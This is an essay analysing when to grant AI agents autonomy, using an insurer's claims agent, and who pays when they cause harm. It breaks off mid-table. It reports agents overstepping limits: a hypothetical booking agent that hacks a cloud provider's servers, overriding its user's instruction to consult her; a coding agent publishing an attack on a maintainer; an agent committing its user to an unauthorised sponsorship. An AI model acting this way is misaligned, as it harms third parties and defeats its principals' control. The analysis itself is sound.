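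Accident reports don't include how often agents did the same job without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. But they prove that a failure is possible, which is valuable evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur calculates that in a test of 520 trials, observing one failure is stronger evidence than observing none if the failure rate at issue is below about 1 in 750.

### Limits in place of evidence

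The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a failure can do. Suppose the insurer will accept an expected loss of £2 per payment. If the worst mistake costs £20,000, the insurer needs to know that such mistakes happen less than once in 10,000 payments, which takes 30,000 clean trials. If a cap limits the worst mistake to £200, the rate only needs to be below 1 in 100, which takes 300 clean trials.

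So cutting the largest possible loss by a factor of 100 cuts the evidence required by the same factor. Setting a payment cap takes an afternoon, while collecting the other 29,700 trials would take well over a year. This is probably the best argument for starting with a narrow range of action, and it doesn't depend on any view about how good AI is.

The method works for payments but not for refusals or accusations of fraud, because the insurer can't cap the harm those cause. Even for payments, the insurer needs to limit the daily total as well as each payment.

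### What waiting is worth

Even when more evidence would help, it may not be worth the delay. Suppose a decision covers two periods, and giving an agent autonomy gains 10 (say, in thousands of pounds) in each. There is a 10% chance that the agent is harmful, in which case it causes harm once, soon after it starts.

First suppose that the harm is 200 and that nobody can undo it. Granting autonomy now gains 20 over the two periods, but the expected harm is 10% of 200, which is also 20, so granting it now is worth 0. If the insurer instead waits one period and learns whether the agent is harmful, it can grant autonomy in the second period only if the agent is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 90% of 10, or 9, which makes it the better choice.

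Now suppose that the harm is 50 and that the insurer can withdraw the grant once it sees the harm. Granting now is worth 10 minus 5, or 5, in the first period. In the second period, the insurer keeps the agent only if it is safe, which is worth another 9, for a total of 14. Waiting is still worth only 9, so the insurer should grant now. When the insurer can withdraw the grant, waiting is better only if the harm exceeds 100.

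In both cases, waiting is worth 9 only because the insurer learns the answer. If it spends the first period doing nothing and then grants autonomy anyway, it has lost a period's gains and faces the same risk as before. A trial on a tenth of the claims is one way to learn. If the gains and harm shrink in proportion and the trial reveals whether the agent is harmful, the four options compare like this:

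| | Harm of 200, irreversible | Harm of 50, grant can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Grant autonomy now | 0 | 14 |
| Wait and learn the answer | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then grant | −10 | 5 |
| Try it on a tenth of claims first | 8 | 9.5 |

With the larger harm, the trial does nearly as well as waiting for a free answer, and free answers are uncommon. If the insurer limits the trial to small, simple claims, so that a harmful agent could do 5 of harm instead of 20, the trial is worth 9.5 and beats both granting autonomy now and waiting. Small trials are often the right choice for this reason, but when the harm is modest and the insurer can easily withdraw the grant, a trial just delays most of the gains.

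The table also assumes that the insurer learns whether an agent is harmful, but real tests miss some harmful agents. If a period of testing without any live claims exposed only half of them, granting autonomy to every agent that passed would be worth −0.5, which is worse than never granting it. The test has to expose at least 53% of harmful agents to be worth relying on. The rule of three matters here too. Suppose a harmful agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 claims. A three-month trial at 50 claims a day covers about 4,500 claims, so there is only a 36% chance that the mistake would happen even once. For harms that rare, the insurer learns very little from a short trial and should rely on limits and on deliberate attempts to make the agent fail.

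Some evidence costs almost nothing to gather. For example, the blind test of refusals in the staged schedule costs the insurer only the savings it would otherwise have made.

### The argument over delay

The main drawback of waiting is losing the good the system would have done in the meantime. That may be a few thousand pounds saved in handlers' wages, or people's lives, as with driverless cars that crash less often than human drivers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic feels this personally, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure just a few years later.

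Competition adds to the pressure. An insurer that takes six weeks to pay will lose customers to one that pays in a day, and the faster insurer may have taken a risk that hasn't gone wrong yet. AI developers have only small leads over their rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's next essay in which he puts the leading American companies no more than a few months apart in most cases, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

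Evidence also goes out of date. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models whose results they published in November had come out after that. If an insurer takes a year to study an agent, the agent may no longer be on sale when the study ends. That is a good reason to avoid long studies of a single model, but not to skip the evidence, since past records are least reliable for agents that change every few months. It makes more sense to build a test that the insurer can rerun in a week whenever the model changes.

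The case for delay is strongest where a mistake would be permanent, but it is also good where others will soon produce the evidence. After the PocketOS deletion, every company with a coding agent could check its own access tokens and backups without having lost anything. A firm that waits six months can learn from six months of other firms' accidents. This wouldn't work if every firm waited, but enough firms seem willing to go first.

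Delay can also give safety work time to catch up, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting developers to slow down. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks the benefits are large, authoritarian states must not get there first, and AI can be built safely. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

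In terms of the two-period example, both men think the possible harm is enormous and irreversible, which favours waiting. They disagree about how long it would take to learn enough and whether rivals would meanwhile build the same thing less carefully. If a rival will do the harm anyway, whoever waits alone gives up the gains and avoids little of the risk. An insurer's decision is much easier, because a rival's reckless claims agent doesn't hurt the insurer's own customers.

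### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that after training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, would like a law that initially sets the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

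Lifland estimates that if Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in place while AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The model's ranges are very wide, so these medians are useful mainly for comparing policies.

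Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Lifland's model predicts that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A shorter delay for every new model could therefore matter more than a longer one-time delay.

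Postponing a danger helps only if people use the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from building more powerful models to projects that include alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the pretraining delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

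A wait of exactly 14 days ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, a weakness that the pretraining delay avoids. Anthropic has enough computers to run 30,000 trials easily in that time, at about 90 an hour. Designing trials that resemble the research the model will actually do would be harder. The wait would be more valuable if the model had to pass a test that Anthropic specified before training finished, and if failing extended the wait. Amodei's proposed law would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, which would give that decision to someone who doesn't lose money for each extra day.

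## Who pays when an autonomous system causes harm?

However long the insurer tests its agent, some mistakes will get through. If the agent misread an exclusion clause and wrongly refused 800 claims, and each household lost a further £1,500 as a result, those losses would total £1.2 million on top of the claims. The argument for letting deployers choose freely assumes that they pay for the harm, so it fails if the households bear that loss.

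British law makes the insurer liable for only part of the £1.2 million. Since 2017, insurance policies have included an implied term that the insurer will pay within a reasonable time, and policyholders can claim damages if late payment costs them money. But an insurer doesn't break that term merely by withholding payment while it has reasonable grounds to dispute the claim. If the clause was ambiguous, the agent's reading may have been reasonable even though it was wrong, in which case the households would bear the £1,500 themselves. The neighbour with the collapsed ceiling can't rely on the term, because she has no policy with the insurer.

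### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can commit the principal to contracts. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's influential summary of agency law, argues in a 2026 article that AI agents don't qualify. Agency requires two persons who have agreed to the relationship, and a human agent owes the principal loyalty and can be sued. *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik's (2026) review of the article, quotes her description of an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". On this view, the insurer is responsible for its claims agent much as it would be for a faulty accounting program, however independently the agent works.

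DeMott would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority from agency law. It binds a principal whose own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a case where the doctrine could matter. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

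Mik thinks the doctrine may be redundant, since the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway. Mik also thinks it may not fit, since people dealing with a company's shopping bot may not see the bot as separate from the company. This is convincing when a bot gives customers wrong information, but less so in the Davos case, where a court would have to decide whether Heyneman was bound by a promise he never authorised. Whatever the court calls the test, it seems fair to decide by what the organisers could reasonably have believed.

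Agency law would also bring consequences that deployers might not like, because a principal is generally treated as knowing what their agent learns in the course of the work. If that rule covered AI agents, the insurer would be treated as knowing every fact in every file, including the line on page nine about a newborn baby in a house without heating. DeMott suggests the rule could simplify litigation, while Mik doubts that courts can apply it to whatever a neural network has stored. The problem is smaller for a claims agent, because the insurer received the letter and would have little basis for objecting if a court assumed it had read it.

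Others would adapt agency law to cover software. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, uses that term for developers because they keep a lasting, mostly hidden influence over agents that supposedly act for the user. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that its developer has set to favour retailers who share their revenue. The developer of an insurer's claims agent could similarly steer households towards repair firms that pay it a commission. If the law treated the agent only as the insurer's tool, the insurer would be liable for a setting it had never seen.

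Lee is right that the deployer doesn't choose everything, but it isn't clear that agency law is the best remedy. The insurer could sue the developer for breach of contract if the contract banned undisclosed commissions, and a legislature could ban them for everyone. Desai and Riedl (2026) suggest that ordinary software engineering can also serve some of agency law's purposes, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. They point particularly to client-server architecture, in which one program has to send another a request to carry out an action. The insurer can discipline a handler after they exceed their authority, but a payment server can block any payment over £500 before it is made.

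### A chatbot, an exchange and a hiring platform

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot said customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the airline's website said they couldn't, and Air Canada refused the refund. It then argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024) because the airline was in effect describing part of its own website as a separate legal entity.

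The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed users of the chatbot a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The ruling is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. The tribunal rejected the idea that a chatbot is responsible for what it says, but a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might still win. The decisions of this small-claims tribunal also don't bind other courts, and the law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought its analysis rather superficial.

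The Singapore case of *Quoine v. B2C2* concerned contracts that two computer programs made without human supervision. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update some security credentials, so its software lost access to outside market prices. A trading program belonging to B2C2 then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

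A contract can fail if one side made a serious mistake and the other side knew about it. In B2C2's case, software made the trades, and no one at either company knew about them at the time. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's highest court held that the test was the programmer's state of mind when he wrote B2C2's program. He hadn't known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who learned what had happened would have attributed it to a gross error.

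The ruling still stands, but it concerned two programs that followed fixed rules. IMDA, whose working group of lawyers discussed the case in 2026, considers it an open question whether the majority's approach extends to AI agents, which may do things their programmers never considered. Suppose the insurer's agent offers £90,000 for a £900 claim. A claimant who notices the extra zeros can't hold the insurer to the offer. But if the claimant's own AI agent accepts it overnight, there may be no programmer whose knowledge is relevant. The dissenting judge's test gives a sensible answer here. Some of the lawyers thought its drawback was uncertainty about which deals would survive, though few people would be in doubt about a price that is wrong by a factor of 100.

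*Mobley v. Workday* is the largest of the three cases and the only one still undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through screening software that Workday sells to employers. He alleges that he was turned down for all of them, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

American employment discrimination statutes apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. The agent here is the company that sells the software, so the ruling is compatible with DeMott's view that software can't be an agent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional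 discrimination but let the claim proceed that the software disproportionately rejected applicants from some groups.

Lin distinguished Workday from the makers of simpler tools, as JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) reports. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40 and emailed the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider would be its agent. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) develops this into a test of how heavily decisions rely on the software's output. If recruiters are free to ignore a recommendation but almost never do, Chang would treat the vendor as having made the decision. The CJEU reasoned similarly about credit scores in SCHUFA.

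One objection is that an agent must be under its principal's control, and employers can't see how Workday's software scores people. Chang replies that employers keep a right of control because they can reconfigure the software, audit its results, overrule it or cancel the contract. That is true, but customers can do most of those things with a spreadsheet too, so whether software counts as an agent or a tool depends almost entirely on how much weight its output is given.

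In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 across the country to join an age discrimination claim against Workday, which disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 she let claims under California law and the federal disability statute go ahead, including an allegation that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of illness (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). Workday denies the allegations and maintains that its tools don't make hiring decisions, and no court has found that it discriminated against anyone. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends, and the two sides were still gathering evidence (*Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, Mealey's, 2026).

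The theory depends on statutes that mention agents, so it won't directly help a household whose insurance claim was refused. But it shows that a developer can be liable for decisions about people it has no contract with.

A person's involvement can also protect the developer. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over false statements that ChatGPT had given a journalist. Chang emphasises that the journalist chose the prompt, read the answer and recognised within about 90 minutes that it was false. Yao describes a contrasting incident from February 2026, in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The operator had let the agent write blog posts and didn't read this one first. Because nobody was there to catch the falsehood before publication, the operator would find it much harder to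 argue that someone else made the decision.

### What the statutes change

California has barred the argument that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that someone else was at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so the statute will matter most when a defendant has no better defense than the system's autonomy. Yao points out that the statute doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

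The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, but for fewer kinds of loss. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it covers software, including AI, that reaches the EU market or enters service after 9 December 2026. If the technology is so complex that a claimant would struggle to prove a defect, the court can presume a defect if the claimant shows one is likely. It can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

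The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It leaves out purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy. If a defective claims agent wrongly refused a household's claim, the results would be roughly these:

| What the household suffers | Can it recover under the directive? |
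|---|---|
| A child becomes seriously ill in an unheated house | Yes, if the defect caused the illness |
| The leak ruins more of the floor while the family waits | Possibly, if the refusal caused the extra damage |
| Damp destroys a computer that a parent uses only for work | No |
| The insurer doesn't pay the £6,000 it owes | No, though the family can sue under the policy |
| The agent refuses claims from one ethnic group more often | No, though discrimination law may apply |

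Most of the harm a claims agent can cause is financial, so the directive will rarely apply. Liability under it also falls mainly on the developer. The insurer would count as a manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use or substantially modified it. It would not count as one merely for giving an agent it bought too much autonomy, even though liability is supposed to discourage that choice.

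In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have filled part of the gap. It would have made carelessness easier to prove against companies using AI as well as those making it. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

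*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Parliament argued about whether to bring back a withdrawn proposal for AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, and wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The disagreement divides the coalition that supports the Commission's president, so a new proposal looks unlikely soon.

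The exploding charger, the best-known argument for a new law, doesn't quite show that one is needed, because the Product Liability Directive will cover such accidents even when software causes them. The stronger case for a new law concerns financial losses, discrimination and careless deployers. Kokalari's reply, the best-known argument on the other side, also falls short because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't give victims a right to compensation, and its rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

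### Alice and the midnight booking

IMDA's May 2026 discussion paper uses a hypothetical case to examine how the law applies. Alice uses a personal assistant agent, sold by Company Y, that can operate a computer much as she would. She keeps her contact and card details in an online document hosted by a cloud company, Z, and tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One evening she asks it to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers, which causes Z further downtime and exposes other customers' files. Some of those customers then have their identities stolen.

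According to its written reasoning, the agent considered the hack a high-impact action and would have consulted Alice, but it expected her to be asleep and the class to fill up. Z had taken standard security measures. Y had warned users in its terms that the agent might do unexpected things and that they remained responsible for its actions.

Z and its customers could sue for negligence, but they would have difficulty at every stage. They would first need to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, and Company Y had no relationship with any of them. A court might not accept a duty to everyone Y's agent could affect, though Y sells its product for use at scale and knows that it needs maintenance.

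They would then need to show carelessness. The model's developer should have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts. Company Y should have tested for this and given Alice ways to supervise the agent. The browser tool's supplier could perhaps have blocked known harmful sites, but the tool itself worked properly. Alice gave sensible instructions. IMDA's group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that she had to constantly watch an assistant meant to save her time. Quite possibly, none of them was careless.

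Proving causation would be expensive even if somebody was at fault, because the agent's behaviour came from its training, Y's design and Alice's instructions. Its written reasoning suggests that a stricter instruction from Alice would have made no difference, since the agent ignored the one she gave. But a model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of why it acted, so a court would need to be careful about relying on it.

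### The type of harm and the manner of harm

Defendants in negligence cases pay only for types of harm that they could reasonably have foreseen, but they don't have to foresee exactly how the harm comes about. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it, and a lamp that a boy had taken fell in and exploded. The House of Lords held the defendant liable for the boy's burns because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

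IMDA's paper applies the distinction to a trading agent that causes financial loss by stealing from other users' accounts. The deployer may never have imagined the theft, but could certainly have foreseen that a trading agent might cause financial loss. On this reasoning, an agent's very strange behavior does not necessarily excuse its deployer.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how a court describes its type. Describing the identity theft in Alice's case as "financial loss" would make almost any harm from software foreseeable, while describing it as "loss from a booking assistant hacking a cloud company" would make almost none foreseeable. A middle description, such as "exposure of personal data by an agent that handles personal data", seems fairer and would probably help Z's customers. The insurer's 800 wrongful refusals don't raise this difficulty, since refusing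 valid claims is the most foreseeable mistake a claims agent can make.

Some members of IMDA's group went further and argued that, because agents are now widely known to behave unpredictably, a company that grants an agent more autonomy foresees and accepts the risk of unintended behaviour. This is persuasive when a deployer has removed a safeguard to save money. For example, an insurer that lets its agent search any outside website for missing invoices could have foreseen that the agent might visit one it shouldn't.

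But the foreseeability rule exists to limit liability to harms that people could have taken into account, and people who know only that something unexpected may happen don't know what to guard against. If courts treated every harm as foreseeable just because agents are unpredictable, defendants would be strictly liable under the name of negligence. Alice would be liable too, although she had no way to judge the risks of the agent she chose to use. Yao argues that the general knowledge that agents go wrong may establish a duty of care, but doesn't divide the blame among several defendants. Yao would use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In Alice's case that point is easy to find, but the log wouldn't show whether Y or the model's developer should have prevented the departure.

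### Paying first and arguing later

IMDA's group also considered how strict liability might work. In one version, Z and its customers could claim the full amount from any of a defined set of companies, such as the model's developer or Company Y, and those companies would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. The law could name one company to pay first so that victims would not have to wait for that dispute to be settled. Britain has a similar rule for self-driving cars, under which the motor insurer compensates the victim and then claims from whoever was at fault.

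Under strict liability, a company that invests in safety should cause fewer accidents and so pay less than one that doesn't. Some of the group objected that the rule treats the two the same, which overstates the problem. Their concern about open-ended liability is more serious. A blasting company can estimate the damage an explosion might do to nearby buildings, but an agent with internet access could expose a million people's files. A firm that can't estimate its possible losses may stay out of the market, or go bankrupt before it has paid most of the victims.

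The group discussed several limits on liability, including a maximum sum, strict liability only for high-risk uses, and a limit based on how many steps separate the victim from the agent. The last could have perverse results. If liability stopped after one step, Z, a company that can insure itself, would receive compensation, but the customers whose identities were stolen would not. A maximum sum is cruder, but it at least doesn't exclude victims because of how the network happens to be designed.

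### How contracts move the loss

Companies usually decide in advance which of them will bear a loss. Disclaimers limit a supplier's liability, like Company Y's warning that users are responsible for whatever the agent does. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would add one, leaving the consumer with all the risk. Singapore and Britain both have statutes that restrict such terms. A British business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, but it can more easily exclude liability for financial losses in contracts with other businesses.

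An **indemnity** is one company's promise to cover another's losses. Workday negotiates these terms with its more than 10,000 business customers, so if Mobley wins, the contracts may determine how much Workday and the employers each pay. Chang regards this as the proper way to share the risk. It works between large companies with good lawyers, but an indemnity is worth only what the other side can pay, and suppliers often cap it. Suppose the claims agent misread the clause because of a fault in the model, and the developer's contract limits its liability to a year's fees of £300,000. If the households can recover their £1.2 million from the insurer, the insurer will bear £900,000 of a loss that the developer caused.

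A **right to rescind** lets a company cancel agreements made by its agent. In IMDA's example, a company whose agents buy goods reviews their purchases once a week, so it negotiates a right to reverse any purchase within a week. This makes a nearly irreversible action reversible, but leaves every seller unsure for a week whether the sale will stand. The insurer could similarly give a household that accepts a reduced payment from the agent 60 days to reopen the settlement, which would shift the cost of a wrong reduction back to the company that chose to automate the decision.

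Under the rule of privity, a contract normally creates rights and duties only for the parties to it, so none of these terms binds anyone else. Alice's acceptance of Y's terms can't take away any claim that Z's customers have against Y. Those customers also can't enforce a promise about security that the model's developer made to Y. Similarly, the neighbour can't rely on the developer's indemnity to the insurer unless the two companies deliberately give her that right.

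Disclaimers can still hurt third parties indirectly. IMDA's paper notes that a disclaimer may affect whether a court finds a duty of care, or how far that duty extends. Courts should be reluctant to reduce what a company owes victims because of a warning those victims never saw.

### What insurers exclude

A company should check whether its insurance covers the rest. Verisk's optional exclusions for generative AI apply to general liability insurance, which covers businesses in America against claims such as injury and property damage. The broadest version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower version removes only cover for personal and advertising injury. A company whose agent published an attack like the one on the software maintainer would probably have no defamation cover with either exclusion in its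 policy.

General liability policies rarely pay for purely financial harm, so the insurer would claim the £1.2 million under its professional liability policy. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a much wider exclusion for such policies, covering claims that arise from any use of AI. Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI failures. These may be better, because an underwriter who is paid to insure an agent has a reason to inspect it. But a deployer can easily end up with an old policy that excludes AI and no new policy that covers it.

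If an insurance policy excludes a harm, the deployer still owes the same amount but must pay it from its own funds. If those funds run out, a victim may get nothing.

### When everyone took care

In Alice's case, the developer, Company Y, Alice and Z may all have acted reasonably, so under negligence law the loss would probably fall on the customers whose identities were stolen. Those customers did nothing except store their files with Z, and they are the only people involved who gained nothing from the agent.

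There is a respectable argument for leaving the loss with the victim when the companies involved were careful. The law does this with many accidents, and nobody compensates a family when a careful neighbour's tree brings down their roof in a freak storm. Making careful companies pay could also keep useful agents off the market. IMDA's group didn't agree on an answer, but it listed factors a court or legislature might weigh, including how clearly companies disclosed the agent's limits, whether those who benefit also bear the risk, how reasonable it was to rely on the agent, and who had insurance.

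Comparing AI systems with human employees gives a strong reason not to make victims bear the loss. If a claims handler carelessly sends a neighbour's medical records to a stranger, the insurer is generally liable, even if it trained and supervised the handler well. If an AI agent does the same thing, no employee has been careless, and the neighbour may have to prove that the insurer itself was. An insurer could therefore reduce its liability by replacing handlers with software, without making anyone safer.

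A legislature could remove that advantage by making a deployer liable whenever it would have been liable for an employee who did the same thing. The neighbour would recover from the insurer, which could then pursue the developer. But the rule wouldn't settle Alice's case. Employers usually aren't liable when an employee abandons the job for their own purposes, and a court would have to decide whether an agent that hacks a server to book a class has abandoned its task or pursued it too hard. Alice also isn't an employer in any useful sense. Company Y is the better candidate to pay because it set the agent's default permissions, earned money from them, and can spread the cost over all its customers.

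## Advising a client: one decision worked through

The insurer's claims director asks the company's lawyer whether it can let the agent "handle claims". The insurer sells household policies in Ireland, and its parent is a Delaware corporation whose board will have to approve the project. Another firm developed the agent and has offered a three-year contract. The figures below are illustrative, and a real client would use its own.

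The lawyer should first ask what the director hopes to gain. Suppose the main complaint is that families with a €300 claim wait nine days for their money. Letting the agent pay small claims would fix that without letting it refuse any. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the German insurer processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, and that customers with simple claims got their money within hours. If the director mainly wants to employ half as many handlers, the agent would have to refuse claims too, and the advice would be much harder to give.

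### Step one: remove what the law forbids

The insurer needs an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR before it can let the agent pay, reduce or refuse a claim alone. For small payments, it could ask on the claim form whether the claimant explicitly agrees to an automatic payment in full. It could promise anyone who doesn't agree a handler's decision within two days, a wait short enough to put little pressure on people to agree. If the agent can't justify paying in full, it passes the claim to a handler without deciding it. Consent is unlikely to work for refusals, since few people would freely agree to let software turn them down.

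The lawyer then turns to insurance law. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) sets out what the EU's insurance authority expects when an AI system falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category, as this one probably does. Existing insurance law still applies, along with a few duties from the AI Act, such as telling customers they are dealing with an AI system. The insurer should match its controls to the system's likely impact, which depends partly on how autonomously it can act and how many customers it affects, including vulnerable ones. If a customer asks, the insurer should explain in plain language how the system influenced a decision that matters to them.

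EIOPA addressed the Opinion to national supervisors and says it creates no new requirements. But supervisors will probably base their questions on it, and EIOPA plans in August 2027, two years after publication, to look at how they are applying it. The insurer will spend much less preparing its answers before it buys the agent than afterwards.

The lawyer must repeat this step for every country or state where the insurer wants to use the agent. The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have required a qualified person to make every decision to refuse or reduce a claim, after analysing the facts and the policy independently of any AI system. The bill died in a Senate committee on 13 March 2026, according to Krapf Legal's *Florida Insurance Law Changes 2026*. For health cover, however, RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven American states that passed laws that year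 to stop an algorithm from making the final decision on a refusal. An American insurer that sells both household and health policies therefore can't assume that one set of permissions will work for both.

Britain has no special AI rulebook for financial firms and isn't planning one, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was, however, expected to publish a guide to good and poor practice later in 2026. If the insurer expects to expand, it could design its refusals to satisfy a rule like Florida's from the start, because rebuilding the process later would cost more.

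### Step two: list the actions separately

"Handling claims" covers at least five actions, and a mistake in each does different damage:

| Action | What a mistake does | Can the insurer put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| **Request documents** | Delays the claim, and may make the claimant give up | Yes, if it notices |
| **Pay in full, up to €500** | Costs the insurer money | Sometimes |
| **Reduce a payment** | Costs the claimant money, often without their knowledge | Yes, if it finds the error |
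| **Refuse a claim** | Leaves the claimant with an unrepaired home | It can pay later, but can't give back a month without heating |
| **Report suspected fraud** | Can make it hard for the claimant to buy insurance for years | Rarely in full |

An agent that asks for a fourth photograph and then a fifth may in effect be refusing the claim, even if each request looks harmless. The insurer should limit the agent to two document requests before a handler takes over, and should count the claims that people abandon.

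In *The Autonomy Mapping Framework*, Mack argues that lawyers, who often begin by drafting the liability clauses, should first establish what the logs record, what the agent decides alone, which other systems it can reach and where a person must intervene. This is good advice, because the people who bought the system may describe it wrongly. The claims director may sincerely believe that the agent "only recommends" refusals when its permissions let it send the letters. The lawyer should ask an engineer to show the actual settings.

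Mack's principle that responsibility should follow control is a sensible way to divide a loss between the insurer and the developer, but the insurer can't use it against a claimant. EIOPA holds insurers ultimately responsible for the AI systems they use, whoever developed them.

Allianz also treats these actions differently. In Australia, it uses several agents to process claims for food that spoiled during a power cut, most of them for no more than 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how one agent looks for fraud, another calculates the payment and a third summarises the process for a person, who decides on the payment. Possible refusals go to experienced handlers. Processing time for the small claims fell from about seven days to less than one. Allianz's experience shows that an insurer can divide the work this way, but it publishes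 no error rates for either country, so we don't know how many claimants get the wrong answer.

### Step three: compare the cost of review with what it saves

A review is worth its cost when

catch rate × error rate × loss per error > cost of the review

Suppose 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those errors. A review costs €8 for about six minutes of a handler's time. A wrong payment costs €300, so reviewing a payment saves an average of 40% × 2% × €300, or €2.40. A wrong refusal costs €6,000, including €4,500 that the insurer should have paid and €1,500 of further harm to the household, so reviewing a refusal saves an average of €48.

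The insurer should therefore stop reviewing small payments. Even a perfect reviewer would save only €6 on each, less than the €8 the review costs. If the agent makes 300 such payments a day, reviewing them costs €2,400 and saves €720. Reviewing 100 refusals costs €800 and saves €4,800.

The result for refusals depends heavily on the catch rate, which was only an assumption. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, and about 5% late in a session. Nobody knows whether claims handlers would do better, so the lawyer should show the client results for the assumed rate and for both of these. The table also includes reductions. It assumes that the agent gets 4% of them wrong, because they involve more judgment, and that each error costs the claimant €800.

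| Saved by reviewing one decision | 40% catch rate | 13.6% catch rate | 5% catch rate |
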